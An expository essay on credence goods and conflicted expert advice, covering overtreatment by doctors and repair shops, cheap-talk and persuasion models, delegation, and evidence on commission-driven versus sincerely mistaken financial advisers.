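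Doctors also overtreat where the profit motive is weaker. Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) sent trained patients to public and private providers in India, each reporting the symptoms of one of three diseases. According to Gottschalk and colleagues' summary, 70 percent of the providers gave unnecessary treatment, and the rate was high in both sectors. Many private providers had no medical qualifications, but they made up for it by working harder, and they diagnosed and treated patients no worse than public providers did. Doctors who worked in both sectors did better in their private clinics on every measure of quality. Depending on patients for income therefore gives a doctor a reason to examine them properly, even though it may also give him a reason to sell them too much.

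### Are doctors better off as patients?

If experts take advantage of ignorance, they should treat well-informed clients better. Chinese doctors seemed to do so in an earlier study by Currie and colleagues, in which some of the test patients showed that they knew about the misuse of antibiotics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics to 39 percent of these patients and 64 percent of the others. But patients can know that antibiotics are overused without knowing whether their own illness requires them. The doctors may have prescribed less because they thought these patients didn't want the drug.

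A patient who is a doctor herself can better judge the advice she gets. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compared American doctors who gave birth with similar mothers who were not doctors. The doctors were about 10 percent less likely to have a caesarean, and their choice of obstetrician explained only about a quarter of the difference. The obstetricians' financial incentives strongly affected the other mothers' chances of a caesarean but had little effect on those of the mothers who were doctors. This is what one would expect if obstetricians recommend profitable operations mainly to patients who can't question them.

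*Is Great Information Good Enough?* (Frakes, Gruber and Jena, 2021) compared doctors and other patients in the American military health system across a wider range of care. It found that doctors received only slightly better care, and not in every case. The two results are compatible if knowledge protects patients mainly when the doctor has a financial reason to recommend the wrong treatment, and less when poor care has one of its many other causes, such as habit, caution or honest disagreement about what works. Doctors may also defer to their own doctors when they are ill.

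Patients can also benefit from their relatives' knowledge. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a 1993 study in which people with a doctor in the family were much less likely to have surgery. A woman's chance of a caesarean also depends on whether she has a doctor or a lawyer in the family. A lawyer can't judge whether she needs the operation, but makes it easier to hold the obstetrician liable if something goes wrong. But families with doctors or lawyers differ from others in many ways, including income and general health, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiments.

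### Telling the expert what is wrong

Most clients have no medical or mechanical training, but they can look up symptoms online. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) tested whether this helps. They bought 12 identical refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so the laptops beeped and would not start. According to websites that interpret such beeps, the most likely cause was the memory, followed by the main board. A technician who opened the laptop could see the fault at once and fix it by pushing the modules back in.

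The experimenters emailed shops in five German cities before the visit. Some emails only described the symptoms. Others added either a guess about the problem that the owner had found online, which was correct or wrong, or a price limit within which the shop could go ahead without asking. The two price limits roughly matched the repair costs implied by the correct and wrong guesses. Of 119 shops, 117 provided some service.

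| What the owner added to the request | Average price in euros |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 |
| A correct guess (memory) | 45 |
| A limit of 50 euros | 47 |
| A wrong guess (main board) | 85, or 67 without one bill of 450 |
| A limit of 200 euros | 87 |

The differences among the first three prices are too small to be statistically reliable, so a correct guess did not help. A wrong guess was expensive, although it should have made no difference to an honest shop. In a later survey of 30 shops, 26 said that a wrong guess probably or certainly would not lengthen such a repair. Shops billed for unnecessary work in 10 of 46 cases after a wrong guess or a high limit, and in 5 of the 71 other cases. Since an owner can't tell whether her guess is right, she does better to keep it to herself, at least if the fault is simple.

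One explanation is that the shop learns from the guess what the owner is prepared to believe. An owner who already suspects the main board won't be surprised by a large bill. A laboratory experiment by Schneider and colleagues (2016) supports this idea. Some clients received a hint about how serious their problem was. When experts could see the hint, they cheated clients who had reason to expect a serious problem more often than the others. The hint left these clients worse off, while clients with reason to expect a minor problem benefited.

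### Ratings and reputation

Kerschbamer and colleagues then took laptops with the same fault to the 58 repair shops in Berlin that had at least three online reviews. All of the shops made the repair. Those rated below the median charged 60 euros on average, and the rest charged 43. With so few shops, the difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, but the researchers had found the same pattern when they looked up the ratings of the shops in the first part of the study. The badly rated shops in that part had also raised their prices most after a wrong guess or a high limit.

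This is a little surprising, because reviewers can't tell whether they needed the repair they paid for. Two assistants sorted about 3,000 of the reviews by content and found that star ratings depended mostly on whether the staff were friendly and whether the computer worked afterwards. Shops that did well on these things also seem to have been more honest about what customers couldn't check.

Fake reviews weaken the connection. Yelp, one of the two rating sites in the study, uses software to select reviews it considers reliable, and it recommended only 23 percent of all reviews of the Berlin shops. Shops with more positive reviews among the recommended ones charged less, but those with more positive reviews among the rest charged more, perhaps because some shops had written them themselves or asked friends to.

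The prospect of repeat business did less to keep experts honest. In Schneider's experiment, the undercover motorist told some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and others that he was about to leave. Mechanics who might see him again charged about 37 percent less for the diagnosis, but their repairs were no better. Customers can easily compare fees but not the choice of repairs, and the mechanics competed only on fees.

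Customers may also reward the wrong behavior. In California's vehicle emission tests, an inspector who also does repairs can create work for himself by failing a car. Hubbard (2002), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts*, found that motorists were 30 percent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This discourages inspectors from inventing faults, but it also gives them a reason to pass cars that pollute. Theorists have described a related problem in which an honest expert avoids a remedy because it might look dishonest. A mechanic who has just had to replace two engines in a row might refuse to replace a third, even if the car needs it, for fear that people will think he always replaces engines. Laboratory experiments have found hardly any sign of this effect, but they have also found that the benefits of reputation are smaller than theory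 predicts.

Competition also has mixed effects. Rasch and Waibel (2018) used undercover garage tests by the German Automobile Association and found that garages overcharged less often when they had more competitors within 10 kilometres, and more often when they were in financial trouble or had little concern for their reputation. But the Zurich dentists overtreated just as often in areas with many practices as in areas with few, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call the overall effect of competition on fraud ambiguous.

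### Second opinions

A patient who doubts what one expert has told her can ask another. Since 2016, German law has entitled patients to a free second opinion before certain operations that doctors are known to overuse, such as spinal surgery. Some Swiss insurers offer discounts of 10 to 15 percent to customers who promise to get a second opinion before certain kinds of surgery.

The Zurich figures suggest that if a patient with the same teeth visited two randomly chosen dentists, both would recommend a filling about 8 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for a single dentist. About 40 percent of the time the two would disagree, and the patient would have to decide which to believe. In a laboratory experiment, Mimra and colleagues (2016) found that experts overtreated less when clients could get a second opinion. But the market as a whole became more efficient only when the second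 visit was cheap, because the clients' additional costs offset some of the savings.

Merely telling an expert about a second opinion did not help clients in two field experiments. The Zurich patient told half of the dentists that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was waiting for another diagnosis. They recommended fillings 27 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the other dentists. Bindra and colleagues (2021) told German computer repair shops that another expert had already looked at the computer, but this neither lowered the price nor made a successful repair more likely. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that shops may expect such a customer to accept their offer, since a third visit would take more time and money and would probably save her less than the second. If so, the customer would do better to compare the two offers without telling either shop about the other.

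A second opinion is also of little use if every expert is dishonest. In a model by Sülzle and Wambach (2005), a market can remain in this state because clients expect the next expert to lie as well and so accept the first recommendation, which lets experts lie safely.

Making it easier to shop around can even lead experts to undertreat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009) modeled one reason. Once a mechanic has honestly told a client that she needs a new gearbox, she can buy one from a cheaper garage that doesn't spend time on diagnosis, and the mechanic earns nothing from his advice. In the model, experts sometimes supply a remedy that is too weak, so that clients remain unsure what they need and have less to gain from going elsewhere. Alger and Salanié (2006) found that experts may overtreat for a similar reason, recommending the costly remedy to everyone so that clients don't learn enough to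 look for a better price.

In *Doing Less for More*, Xu, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe another reason to undertreat, which depends on the client coming back. In an invented example, a car has a serious problem, and the mechanic would earn 150 euros from the proper repair and 50 from a cheap fix that won't last. If he recommends the proper repair, half his customers go elsewhere for a second opinion, so he earns an average of 75 euros. If everyone accepts the cheap fix and 80 percent return for the proper repair when it fails, he earns an average of 50 + 0.8 × 150 = 170 euros.

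This works only if enough customers return, which Xu and colleagues expect when going back is easier than finding someone new. If finding a new mechanic became just as easy, this motive should weaken, so the effect of easier search depends on which kind of undertreatment is more common. In their model, it also helps if experts can see other experts' earlier diagnoses. But a larger share of honest experts can leave clients worse off, because clients become more trusting and the remaining dishonest experts have more reason to take advantage of them.

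### Separating the diagnosis from the remedy

Lu's testers separated the prescription from the sale by saying they would buy the drugs elsewhere, and the doctors then prescribed no more to insured patients than to uninsured ones. Separation doesn't guarantee the right treatment, however, because it removes the doctor's financial reason to recommend too much without giving him one to get the treatment right. In a laboratory experiment by Greiner, Zhang and Tang (2017), participants played doctors and patients. When one doctor diagnosed and another supplied the treatment, overtreatment fell by 26 percent but undertreatment rose by 19 percent. The overall gain in efficiency was only 5 percent and may have been due to chance.

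Bester and Dahm proposed a way to give an expert a reason to diagnose carefully. In their model, nobody can observe the effort a careful diagnosis takes, and only the client knows whether the cheap remedy worked. She pays a fixed total for that remedy, split between one expert who diagnoses the problem and another who treats it. If she reports that the remedy failed, the first expert gets a smaller share and the second a larger one. Her report doesn't change what she pays, so she has no reason to lie. The first expert loses money if he recommends the cheap remedy carelessly. But the second earns more when the remedy fails, so the scheme could backfire if he can botch the work unnoticed.

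In the 2010s, China tried to weaken the link between prescriptions and income on a large scale by abolishing the 15 percent markup on drugs in public hospitals. *The VIP Effect in Medicine*, a 2026 conference paper on hospital patients in Changsha, notes that this gave doctors less reason to prescribe drugs but more reason to provide other services. In *Physician Agency in China* (2019), Wu examined a related rule that required doctors to reduce drugs' share of medical spending. Doctors prescribed less but increased other spending enough to keep the total unchanged, and they made this switch only for insured patients.

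## How much can a client learn from an adviser who wants something different?

A doctor who earns nothing from the drugs he prescribes may still want his patient to have more treatment than she would choose if she knew what he knows, perhaps because he fears blame for doing too little. Economists call his advice "cheap talk", because giving it takes no money or effort and she can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a client can learn from cheap talk when she knows that the adviser wants something different.

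In the standard version of the model, the right decision is a number between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the adviser knows which is correct. In an invented example, a mayor has to decide how many millions of euros to spend on repairing a bridge. An engineer has inspected the bridge and knows the right sum, but he would like her to spend 0.1 million more, because people would blame him for a collapse but not for wasted money. This difference is the adviser's bias, *b*, and the mayor knows its size. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between what the mayor spends and what that person wants her to spend, so doubling the difference quadruples the loss.

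### Why only vague advice is believable

The engineer can't credibly name the exact sum. If the mayor believed every number, the engineer would say 0.6 when he knew the answer was 0.5. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add 0.2, and so on without end.

He can, however, credibly say whether the right sum is below or above 0.3. If the mayor believes him, she will spend the middle of the range he names, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the right sum is 0.2, the engineer wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below". When it is 0.4, he wants 0.5 and truthfully says "above". At exactly 0.3 he wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. He never gains by lying, because saying "above" when the right sum is below 0.3 would raise spending by half a million, which is more than he wants.

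The dividing line has to be at a point *t* where the engineer doesn't care which message he sends. The mayor spends *t*/2 if the engineer says "below" and (1 + *t*)/2 if he says "above", and the point halfway between these sums is *t*/2 + 1/4. An engineer at the line wants *t* + *b*. Setting the two equal gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*, or 0.3 when *b* is 0.1. A line at 0.5 would not work, because the mayor would then spend 0.25 or 0.75, and an engineer who knew that the right sum was 0.45 would want 0.55 and say "above".

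As the bias grows, the lower range shrinks, and at *b* = 0.25 it disappears. If the bias is larger than that, even an engineer who knew that the bridge needed no repairs would rather have the mayor spend 0.5 than nothing. He would say "above" whatever he had found, so the mayor learns nothing from him and spends 0.5.

With a smaller bias, the engineer can use more than two messages. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale from 0 to 1 has a length of only 1. With a bias of 0.01, there is room for seven ranges.

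The mayor in this model allows for the engineer's bias, so he doesn't deceive her and on average she spends the right amount, but she has less detail to go on. Without advice she would spend 0.5, and her average squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. The average squared error within a range of length *L* is *L*²/12, so with two messages hers is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031. The vagueness hurts the engineer too. His average loss is 0.041, and it would fall to 0.010 if he could commit to telling her the exact truth.

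According to Hasani Balyani and colleagues' review of laboratory studies, people in the adviser's role reveal less as interests diverge, as the theory predicts, but they often reveal more than it predicts, and the same paper found this in language models too. Getting some information of her own may help the client less than she expects, because it can make the adviser's messages less informative, as Moreno de Barreda (2010) shows in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*.

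### Letting the adviser decide

If the mayor gave the engineer control of the budget, he would overspend by 0.1 every time. Her squared error would be 0.010, about a third of what it is when she listens to his advice and decides for herself. She would get the same result if she believed whatever number he named. A gullible client does better here than a suspicious one, provided the engineer knows she is gullible, because he has no need to be vague with her.

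The table compares the mayor's average squared error at different levels of bias. Without advice it is always 0.083.

| Adviser's bias | Credible messages | Error with the best possible advice | Error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | None | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.083 | 0.090 |

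In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) shows that a client should let the adviser decide as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the bridge example, the limit is a bias of about 0.29. Between 0.25 and 0.29, the mayor does best to let the engineer decide, even though she could learn nothing from his advice. A bias of 0.1 million would matter much less if the right sum could be anything up to 10 million, so a client who knows less can have more reason to delegate.

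Delegation looks this good partly because the mayor knows the engineer's bias. If the bias were larger than she thought, he could do more damage by controlling the budget than by advising her, since she would never spend more than 0.65 on his advice. The advantage of delegation can also disappear when the decision is a simple yes or no. In *Accept or Reject*, delegation and advice lead to the same outcome if the client has no information of her own, because the adviser only has to say "accept" or "reject" and no finer detail is lost. And if the adviser still has to choose what to investigate, as in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, he investigates what matters to him when he will make the decision himself, but has a reason to find out what matters to the client when he has to persuade her.

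### Who really decides

Many clients keep the right to decide but rarely use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call that right "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". For instance, shareholders formally control the board, but top executives may dominate it. Those executives often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose.

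In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and her subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. Either may fail, and a bad project can do serious harm. Suppose the best project for a chief executive is worth 100 to her, and she has time to study the options properly in 20 percent of cases. Her division manager succeeds in 80 percent of cases and recommends his own favourite, which is worth 60 to her on average. If she knows the options, she chooses for herself. If only he knows them, she accepts his proposal, because picking another project blindly would be worse. She therefore chooses in 20 percent of cases and he chooses in 64 percent. In the remaining 16 percent neither knows enough, and no project goes ahead. Her expected gain is 20 + 0.64 × 60, or about 58, before counting her time.

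If she gave him the right to decide and neither of them changed how hard they worked, her expected gain would fall to 52. But he would have more reason to study the options, because she could no longer overrule him. With her own effort unchanged, she would be better off giving him that right if his success rate rose above 96 percent.

Real authority can also shift without any change in the rules. If the chief executive takes on more divisions and can study the options in only 5 percent of cases, the manager's choice goes through 76 percent of the time. Urgent decisions have a similar effect. A chief executive can even learn less by keeping formal authority, since a subordinate whose aims differ enough from hers may withhold information she could use to overrule him.

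### Choosing which test to run

An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing which information to gather. Suppose a doctor wants as many patients as possible to have surgery, but only 30 of every 100 need it. A patient agrees to surgery if there is at least a 50% chance that she needs it. The doctor chooses which test to run, but he must report the result honestly, and the patient knows how accurate the test is.

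Suppose 30 of 100 patients need surgery, and patients agree to it only if they have at least an even chance of needing it. With no test, each patient has a 30 percent chance, so nobody agrees. With a perfect test, 30 patients agree. A doctor who wants more of them to agree does better with a less accurate test that comes out positive for all 30 patients who need surgery and also for 30 of the 70 who don't. A patient with a positive result then has an even chance of needing surgery, so all 60 agree. The doctor can't persuade more than 60, because at least half of those who agree must need the operation and only 30 patients do.

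On average, patients do no better with this test than with no test at all, even though the doctor never lies and they draw the right conclusion from the result. At even odds, a patient is just barely willing to have surgery, because the expected benefit only equals the expected harm.

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced this idea in 2011 as Bayesian persuasion, named after Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Their original example uses the same percentages, but in it a prosecutor chooses an investigation to persuade a judge. The doctor's strategy works only because he can't misreport the result. If he could, he would call every test positive, and patients would ignore him, as the mayor ignores an engineer with too large a bias.

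Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, study a monopolist expert who sets his own prices and announces a test for whether the client's problem is minor or serious. With some probability a monitor forces him to report the result truthfully, and otherwise he can report whatever he likes. If the monitor always intervenes, the expert chooses a perfectly accurate test and sets the price of each remedy equal to the client's loss from leaving that problem untreated. She gets the right remedy but is no better off than if she had gone without treatment.

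More monitoring generally doesn't help the client in this model, because a more credible expert can charge more. Even if someone else sets the prices, monitoring doesn't improve her best possible outcome. Forcing the price down can hurt her if it gives the expert less reason to reveal information. As in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, equal markups allow the best combined outcome for expert and client.

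### Recommending what the client will accept

The mayor's decision was a single number, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that cheap talk about a single number works only if the incentive to exaggerate isn't too large. Comparisons can be credible even when the conflict of interest is larger. For example, a salesman who earns the same commission on two washing machines may oversell both, but he has no reason to lie about which one suits the customer better.

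This can break down if the customer might buy neither option and the two already look different to her. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) illustrates this with two projects. The first is risky and worth either 1 or 7, with equal chance. The second is safer and worth either 4 or 6. A chief executive knows the actual values and advises a board that doesn't. He and the board value the projects in the same way, but the board can also fund neither, which is worth 5.2 to the board and nothing to him.

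If the adviser always recommended the better project, a recommendation for the risky one would mean that it was worth 7, and the board would accept. He would recommend the safe project whenever the risky one was worth 1. The safe project would then be worth 5 on average, less than the board gets by doing nothing, so the board would reject it. Knowing this, he would recommend the risky project even when it was worth only 1, because he prefers that to no project at all.

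In the resulting compromise, the adviser recommends the risky project a third of the time when it is worth 1 and the safe one is worth 4. This makes his recommendations of the safe project more convincing, since they now more often mean that it is worth 6. The board accepts those recommendations a quarter of the time, and always accepts the risky project when he recommends it. Che and colleagues call this pandering, meaning that he favours the option that looks better once he has recommended it. Here that is the risky project, even though it is worth 4 on average and the safe one 5.

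The board gets 5.75 on average. It would have got 6 if it had let him choose, because he would always have picked the better project. It would also have got 6 if doing nothing had been worth only 5, because it would then have accepted either recommendation and he could have been honest. A more attractive alternative to the projects can therefore leave the client worse off. If doing nothing is worth more than 5.5, the board ignores him.

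Dessein finds that a client who delegates usually does worse if she keeps a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is partly because an adviser who fears a refusal recommends what the client will accept, even when both would prefer something else.

### What silence gives away

Some advisers can prove what they say, for example by showing a document. They can't get away with lying, but they can leave things out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such cases to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Their argument suggests that leaving things out shouldn't work.

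Suppose an independent agency grades investment funds from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. An adviser who wants to sell a fund can show the client its grade or keep quiet. If the client learned nothing from silence, she would assume an average grade of 3, so advisers with a 4 or a 5 would show it. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so advisers with a 3 would show it too. That would leave only 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so advisers with a 2 would also show it. In the end, only advisers with a 1 keep quiet, and the client can infer the grade from their silence.

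Each step requires the client to know that the adviser has a grade he could show. If half the funds have no grade and she can't tell which, an adviser who shows no grade may not have one. If ungraded funds are as good on average as graded ones, advisers with a 3 or higher still show their grades, but those with a 1 or 2 don't. The client then values a fund without a visible grade at about 2.6, which is too high for the funds whose grades are hidden.

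A client who has never heard of the grades doesn't notice that anything is missing, so the argument doesn't apply to her. If a surgeon recommends a knee operation without mentioning physiotherapy, the patient can wonder why he left it out only if she already knows that physiotherapy sometimes works instead.

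## Do financial advisers give bad advice for the commission or because they believe it?

A financial adviser who recommends an expensive fund without mentioning a cheap one may want the commission he earns for selling it, or he may believe the expensive fund is worth its price. The client may not know which. A patient can have the same doubt about a surgeon who recommends an operation without mentioning physiotherapy, because the surgeon may want the fee or may believe the operation works better.

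Much of the argument concerns actively managed funds, whose managers pick the investments they expect to do best and charge for the work. An index fund copies a whole market and usually costs much less. If 100,000 euros earns 5 percent a year before fees, a fund that charges 0.2 percent a year turns it into about 255,000 euros after 20 years, and one that charges 2 percent turns it into about 181,000. The client in the expensive fund ends up with about 75,000 euros less, but she sees only that her savings have grown by about 81,000.

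A greedy adviser and a sincere one can recommend the same fund, so economists have to look at more than the recommendation. If an adviser wants the commission, his advice should change when the rules on commissions change, and he has no reason to buy what he sells. A sincere adviser should own the same kind of fund and keep it even when he no longer has clients to impress.

### Evidence for the commission

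Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some had chased returns by moving money into whatever had recently gone up. An adviser can profit from this mistake because he may earn something each time the money moves. Others held a lot of stock in a single company. An adviser gains by correcting that mistake, because he earns nothing on the stock until the client sells it and buys a fund. Another group held a well-diversified mix of index funds with very low fees, which needed no correction but left the adviser little to earn.

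Advisers encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a good, cheap portfolio of index funds. An adviser who knew better and cared only about his clients would have discouraged the returns-chasing and left the index funds alone. Advisers who wanted the fees would be expected to give this advice, but an adviser who honestly believes in actively managed funds would also tell a client to give up her index funds.

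Advisers will find it harder to believe sincerely in a product that is worse for the customer whatever happens. Whole life insurance combines a payment on death with a savings plan. Term insurance pays only if the customer dies within a set period, so it costs much less. Suppose a whole life policy costs 1,000 euros a year and a term policy with the same payment on death costs 100. A customer who buys the term policy can put the other 900 euros in the bank each year. If her savings always exceed what the whole life policy would have paid on top of the same cover, she is better off whether she lives or dies, and economists call the whole life policy strictly dominated.

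*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) reports a series of field experiments with life insurance agents in India. The research took place in Chennai in 2010 and 2011, according to J-PAL's *Bad Advice*. The agents overwhelmingly recommended strictly dominated products that paid them high commissions. They also seemed more interested in how much the customer would pay than in how much cover she needed. This doesn't prove that the agents knew their advice was bad, because some may never have done the arithmetic.

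A rule change during the study gives better evidence of motive. Agents had to start disclosing their commission on one product. In a 2013 draft, Anagol and colleagues report that agents then recommended other products that also paid high commissions but did not require disclosure. The rule had not made the first product any worse for customers, so agents who had recommended it on its merits had no reason to stop, unless customers had started to refuse it.

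### Advisers with misconduct records

Some advisers clearly do wrong. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7 percent of American advisers had misconduct records, as did more than 15 percent at some of the largest firms. Their data cover every adviser in the country from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*. About a third of those with records were repeat offenders. In a 2016 draft, Egan and colleagues found that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

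Firms do punish misconduct, but other firms weaken the punishment by hiring some of the offenders. About half of advisers caught in misconduct lose their jobs, and 44 percent of those find another in the industry within a year, so roughly 70 percent of all those caught remain in the business.

The records are public, but unsophisticated investors don't know they exist, according to PLANADVISER. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was most common at firms that serve individual savers, and in counties where incomes are high but many people are elderly or have little education. They suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and look for clients who won't check their records, while others keep a clean record to attract clients who do check.

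These figures are poor evidence about ordinary advisers who recommend expensive funds, because investors complain only about problems they notice, and they may never notice high fees. The 7 percent therefore probably understates how many advisers put their own interests first. But that doesn't mean the rest of the industry's costly advice is all undetected misconduct.

### Evidence for sincere belief

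*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compares what Canadian advisers sold with what they bought for themselves. The sample covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms between 1999 and 2013 (CXO Advisory, *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*). Advisers typically invested their own money as they told their clients to. They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and held too few investments. After costs, their returns were about −3 percent a year, similar to their clients'.

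CXO Advisory also reports that, before fees, clients earned 0.14 percent more than investments of similar risk would have, while advisers earned 0.68 percent less. This suggests that fees caused most of the underperformance, and that the advisers weren't keeping better investments for themselves. In a 2016 draft, Linnainmaa and colleagues calculated that advisers would have done better with their clients' portfolios than with their own.

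Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept holding expensive portfolios after they left the industry. This is hard to explain if they bought expensive funds only so that they could truthfully tell clients they owned them, because former advisers no longer have clients to persuade.

Commissions still had some influence on advice. In an earlier draft, from 2015, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. But most of the variation in advisers' earnings came from differences in their beliefs. Two advisers with the same pay scheme can cost their clients very different amounts if one believes in frequent trading and the other doesn't.

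The Canadian results weaken the case against the advisers in the American audit. If advisers chase returns with their own savings, they may be sincere when they encourage a client to do the same. The results are less helpful in explaining why the Indian agents changed their recommendations when one commission became visible. An adviser who owns expensive funds may also believe in active management and still let the commission decide which of two equally expensive funds he sells.

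Commissions may also influence which beliefs are common among advisers. If advisers who believe in expensive funds earn more, they have more reason to stay in the business than advisers who favour index funds. Firms can also hire people who hold that belief, or teach it to the people they hire. An industry that pays by commission could therefore fill up with advisers who sincerely believe in costly products.

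### Why the cause matters to the client

Suppose 100 advisers all recommend an expensive fund, 30 of them for the commission and 70 because they believe in it. If commissions are banned, the 30 may change their advice, but the other 70 have no reason to, and their clients will keep paying the high fees. A ban might still help in the long run if it changes who becomes an adviser. Alpha Architect's *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, a summary of the Canadian study, notes that bans on commissions and duties to act for the client have not completely solved the problem of costly advice.

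Sincere error is also harder for the client to detect than deliberate bad advice. A suspicious client might ask what the adviser owns himself. That would expose an adviser who sells investments he would never buy, but it wouldn't have exposed most of the Canadian advisers, whose own portfolios were as bad as the ones they recommended. The client couldn't detect the error from the adviser's manner either, because an adviser who believes his own advice sounds confident giving it.

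A client also cannot correct for her adviser's error the way the mayor corrected for the engineer's known bias. If she knows the commission on a fund, she has some idea of how much the adviser wants to sell it, but she cannot tell from the commission whether he understands fees.

### Going along with the client's mistake

The Indian agents catered to what uninformed customers already believed, even when those beliefs were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with sincere advice, since an agent who said what he thought would give two customers with the same needs the same recommendation.

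An agent who cares only about his commission may still recommend a product the customer already likes over one that pays him more, because she is more likely to buy it and he earns nothing if she walks out. The simplest theory, in which a greedy agent recommends whatever pays most, ignores this risk of losing the sale. An adviser who panders to a sceptical board faces a similar choice. The danger for the client is that when the agent agrees with her guess, she leaves thinking that an expert has checked it.

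The possibility of losing the sale can also improve advice. Cafemutual, an Indian trade publication, reports that insurance agents gave better advice when auditors said they had already spoken to another agent. Dentists in Zurich and computer shops in Germany did no better when they heard about another opinion. Perhaps an insurance customer can compare two offers more easily than the owner of a broken computer can. But the contrast may not mean much, because the Indian study was based on sixty pilot audits, according to Cafemutual.

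### Disclosing the conflict

In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and lets everyone do business as before. It also seems bound to help, since a client who knows about a commission can be more skeptical of the advice.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this in the laboratory. Clients estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jar properly and then suggest a value. Clients earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when their client's estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and only some of their clients learned of this.

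Advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who did not, and clients who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough. If disclosure leads an adviser to add 4 dollars to his suggestion and the client to subtract only 2, her estimate ends up 2 dollars higher than it would have been without disclosure.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the additional bias. An adviser who expects the client to discount his advice has a strategic reason to exaggerate further. He may also feel that he has done his moral duty by warning her, and that anything she loses afterwards is her own fault. Psychologists call this second reason moral licensing, and it has no counterpart in the theory of cheap talk.

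Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined both mechanisms in further experiments and also found that clients discounted biased advice better when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice. This comparison should also help when the adviser sincerely believes the bad advice, because the client doesn't have to know why the two recommendations differ. But she needs an unbiased adviser, and if she could easily find one, she might not need the biased one.

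Outside the laboratory, a client also deals with the adviser in person. Disclosing a conflict of interest can make her trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, since refusing may look like an accusation. People rarely seek a second opinion on such advice, partly because of the cost and partly because they don't want to insult their adviser.

Some later experiments did not find that disclosure does harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge these mixed results and note that feedback, penalties or social norms reduced the perverse effects in some studies. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor or financial adviser who has convinced himself that his recommendation is right gives the client no such signal. This objection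 is fair, but the coin-jar experiment was arguably also unrealistic, because it left out the adviser's reputation.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, add reputation to a similar experiment, again with jars of coins. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But coins are an easy case for reputation, because somebody can count them and check the advice. An investor who judges her adviser by his results has to separate his skill from luck, which can take many years.

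Disclosure failed in another way with the Indian agents, because the rule covered only one product and they avoided it by selling something else. A rule that covered every product would prevent this, but it would still work only if clients knew what to do with the information.

### A legal duty to the client

An alternative to warning the client is to require the adviser by law to put the client's interests first, which is called a fiduciary duty. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) imposes this duty on people who give investment advice about workplace pensions, and the tax code has similar rules for individual retirement accounts. As Mondaq's *What's Old Is New Again* explains, these fiduciaries generally can't accept pay that varies with their advice, such as commissions, unless they meet the conditions of an exemption.

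In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied sales of variable annuities, insurance contracts in which the buyer's savings go into investment funds and can later provide an income. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling the more expensive annuities. Egan and colleagues estimate that sales were four times as sensitive to what brokers stood to earn as to what was good for investors.

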